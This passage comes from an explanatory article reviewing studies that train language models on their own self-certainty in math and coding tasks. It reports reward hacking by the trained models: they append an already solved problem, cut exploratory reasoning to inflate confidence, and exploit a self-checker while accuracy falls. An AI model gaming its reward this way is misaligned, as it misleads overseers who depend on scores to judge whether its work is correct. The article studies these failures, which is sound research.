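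Intuitor also worked on larger models, though it needed some changes. Qwen2.5-14B reached 77.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.8% when trained on correct answers. With the original settings, the 7-billion-parameter version failed at the very start of training. After solving the given problem, it went on to an unrelated one more and more often. Zhao and colleagues fixed this with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per problem.

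A similar failure occurred when a frozen copy of the original model computed the scores. After about 100 steps, the model in training had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Text about a solved problem is easy to predict, so it raised the average score while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model in training computed its own scores. Maximizing self-certainty directly, without comparing responses in a group, raised accuracy at first but also ended in collapse.

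### Longer training on code

Jin and colleagues, including Zhao and Song from the original paper, tested the idea on programming. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 problems with each of four confidence scores as the reward, and with real tests as the reward for comparison, then measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200. Training on real tests gave 15.4% accuracy at step 100.

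The most visible change was in response length, which averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10. By step 100, the average had fallen to between 731 and 1,049 tokens for the four models trained on confidence, but only to about 5,300 for the model trained on tests. Words associated with reasoning became less than half as frequent, and repetition increased. Training on confidence had taught the model to raise its average certainty by leaving out the exploratory text where its certainty was low, but it needed that text to solve hard programming problems.

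Zhao and colleagues saw responses get longer rather than shorter. Their 3-billion-parameter base model began with short solutions, and explaining more may have made its later tokens easier to predict. A reasoning model begins with long traces full of doubt, so shortening them is the easier way to raise average certainty. This explanation fits both results, but neither paper tests it.

The settings also differed. Jin and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the original model in their main runs. When they added the same penalty that Zhao and colleagues used, accuracy declined more slowly and was 13.0% after 80 steps. Sampling 8 or 12 responses per problem instead of 16 also seemed to help, but those runs stopped by step 80, so they don't show whether the decline was avoided or only delayed. A higher sampling temperature raised peak accuracy to 15.8%, but accuracy then fell to 11.0%.

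Short training on self-certainty can still save some work. Jin and colleagues took models from several points in the run and trained them on real tests for another 40 steps.

| Steps on self-certainty | Accuracy after 40 more steps on real tests |
|---|---|
| 50 | 15.1% |
| 80 | 12.5% |
| 105 | 12.0% |

Stopping at step 50 gave about the same accuracy as using tests throughout. After step 50, the damage was hard to undo because the model's samples had become so alike that further training had little difference between good and bad ones to learn from. On math, Zhao and colleagues got a better result with the same order, reaching 67.2% on MATH500 with one pass on self-certainty followed by one on correct answers. Two passes on correct answers reached 64.4%, a difference of 14 questions.

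### When this kind of training helps

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied why training on a model's own signals works at first and then fails. They attribute this pattern to sharpening, in which training makes the model's already likely outputs even more likely.

Their proof covers a reward for matching the majority answer. Suppose responses with that answer have a total probability of $p$. If training fully optimizes the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, the new probability is

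$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% goes to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Each round multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the model eventually always gives the answer it favored at the start, which would be 50 on the glasses question. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, and the proof assumes that the majority answer never changes. He et al. extend the analysis to self-certainty and other confidence scores.

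They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on single problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 of 25 cases, training made the model more confident in its original answer without changing whether that answer was right. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

In training on a set of about 17,000 math problems, accuracy rose and then fell with each of five rewards. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, while rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest and did not collapse within one pass over the data. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues could find, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

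In Jin and colleagues' tests, by contrast, self-certainty declined further than the other three scores. The tasks and starting models both differ, so it isn't clear which matters. Self-certainty may decline less when the model starts out writing short solutions, as base models usually do on math.

The amount of training data makes a large difference. With majority voting as the reward, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more collapsed. Training on the small sets also changed the model much less overall. He and colleagues therefore recommend such rewards for adapting a model to a small set of questions it is about to answer. Training on the 40 problems of one AMC competition improved results on those problems and on AIME 2024. Jin and colleagues did the same with self-certainty on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, and accuracy on those problems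 fell from 16% to 10%. That set is larger than those on which training stayed stable, and it uses code instead of math.

An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the gains don't come from learning correct answers. They chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and training on those wrong answers still improved accuracy on AIME and AMC problems. The model presumably learned general habits, such as finishing its solutions in the right format or digressing less, which helped on problems where its majority answer was already right.

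Whether that is true depends on the model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to choose which model to train, since measuring it needs no answer key and took less than a fifth of the tokens.

For longer training, they favor rewards that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as those from running a program or checking a proof. In a small test on arithmetic puzzles, they had the model check its own finished answers, which is much easier than finding them. This worked better than rewarding average log-probability. The model began to exploit the checker around step 200, but the checks then became more accurate again and the share of solved puzzles kept rising.

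### What the training does to the score

Two studies tested whether self-certainty still separated right from wrong responses after training, and they got opposite results. On MATH500, Zhao et al. found that it separated them better after training on self-certainty than after training on correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, Jin et al. found that at step 105 it separated them less well after training on self-certainty than after training on real tests. Self-certainty had risen for both right and wrong programs, and the two groups' scores overlapped more.

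The first result comes from a model that was still performing well, and the second from one that was already collapsing. Training may make the score more reliable for a while and then less reliable, although the results could also differ because one involved math and the other code. Both tests pooled responses to many questions, so neither shows how well the trained models' scores would rank several answers to the same question.

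The rise in self-certainty also makes a fixed acceptance threshold unreliable. Before training on code, Jin and colleagues' model had an average self-certainty of 23.8. By step 100, the models rewarded for confidence averaged between 30.6 and 36.2. A system that accepted responses above 28 would have rejected most of them before training and accepted most afterwards, even though the programs got worse. With real tests as the reward, the average rose only to 24.5.

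Best-of-N can only select high-scoring mistakes that the model already makes. Training changes the model over thousands of responses, so it can produce new kinds of high-scoring mistakes, such as the appended problems and the missing reasoning. Optimizing self-certainty therefore makes it a less reliable measure of correctness, and the longer the training runs, the more its results need checking against another measure.
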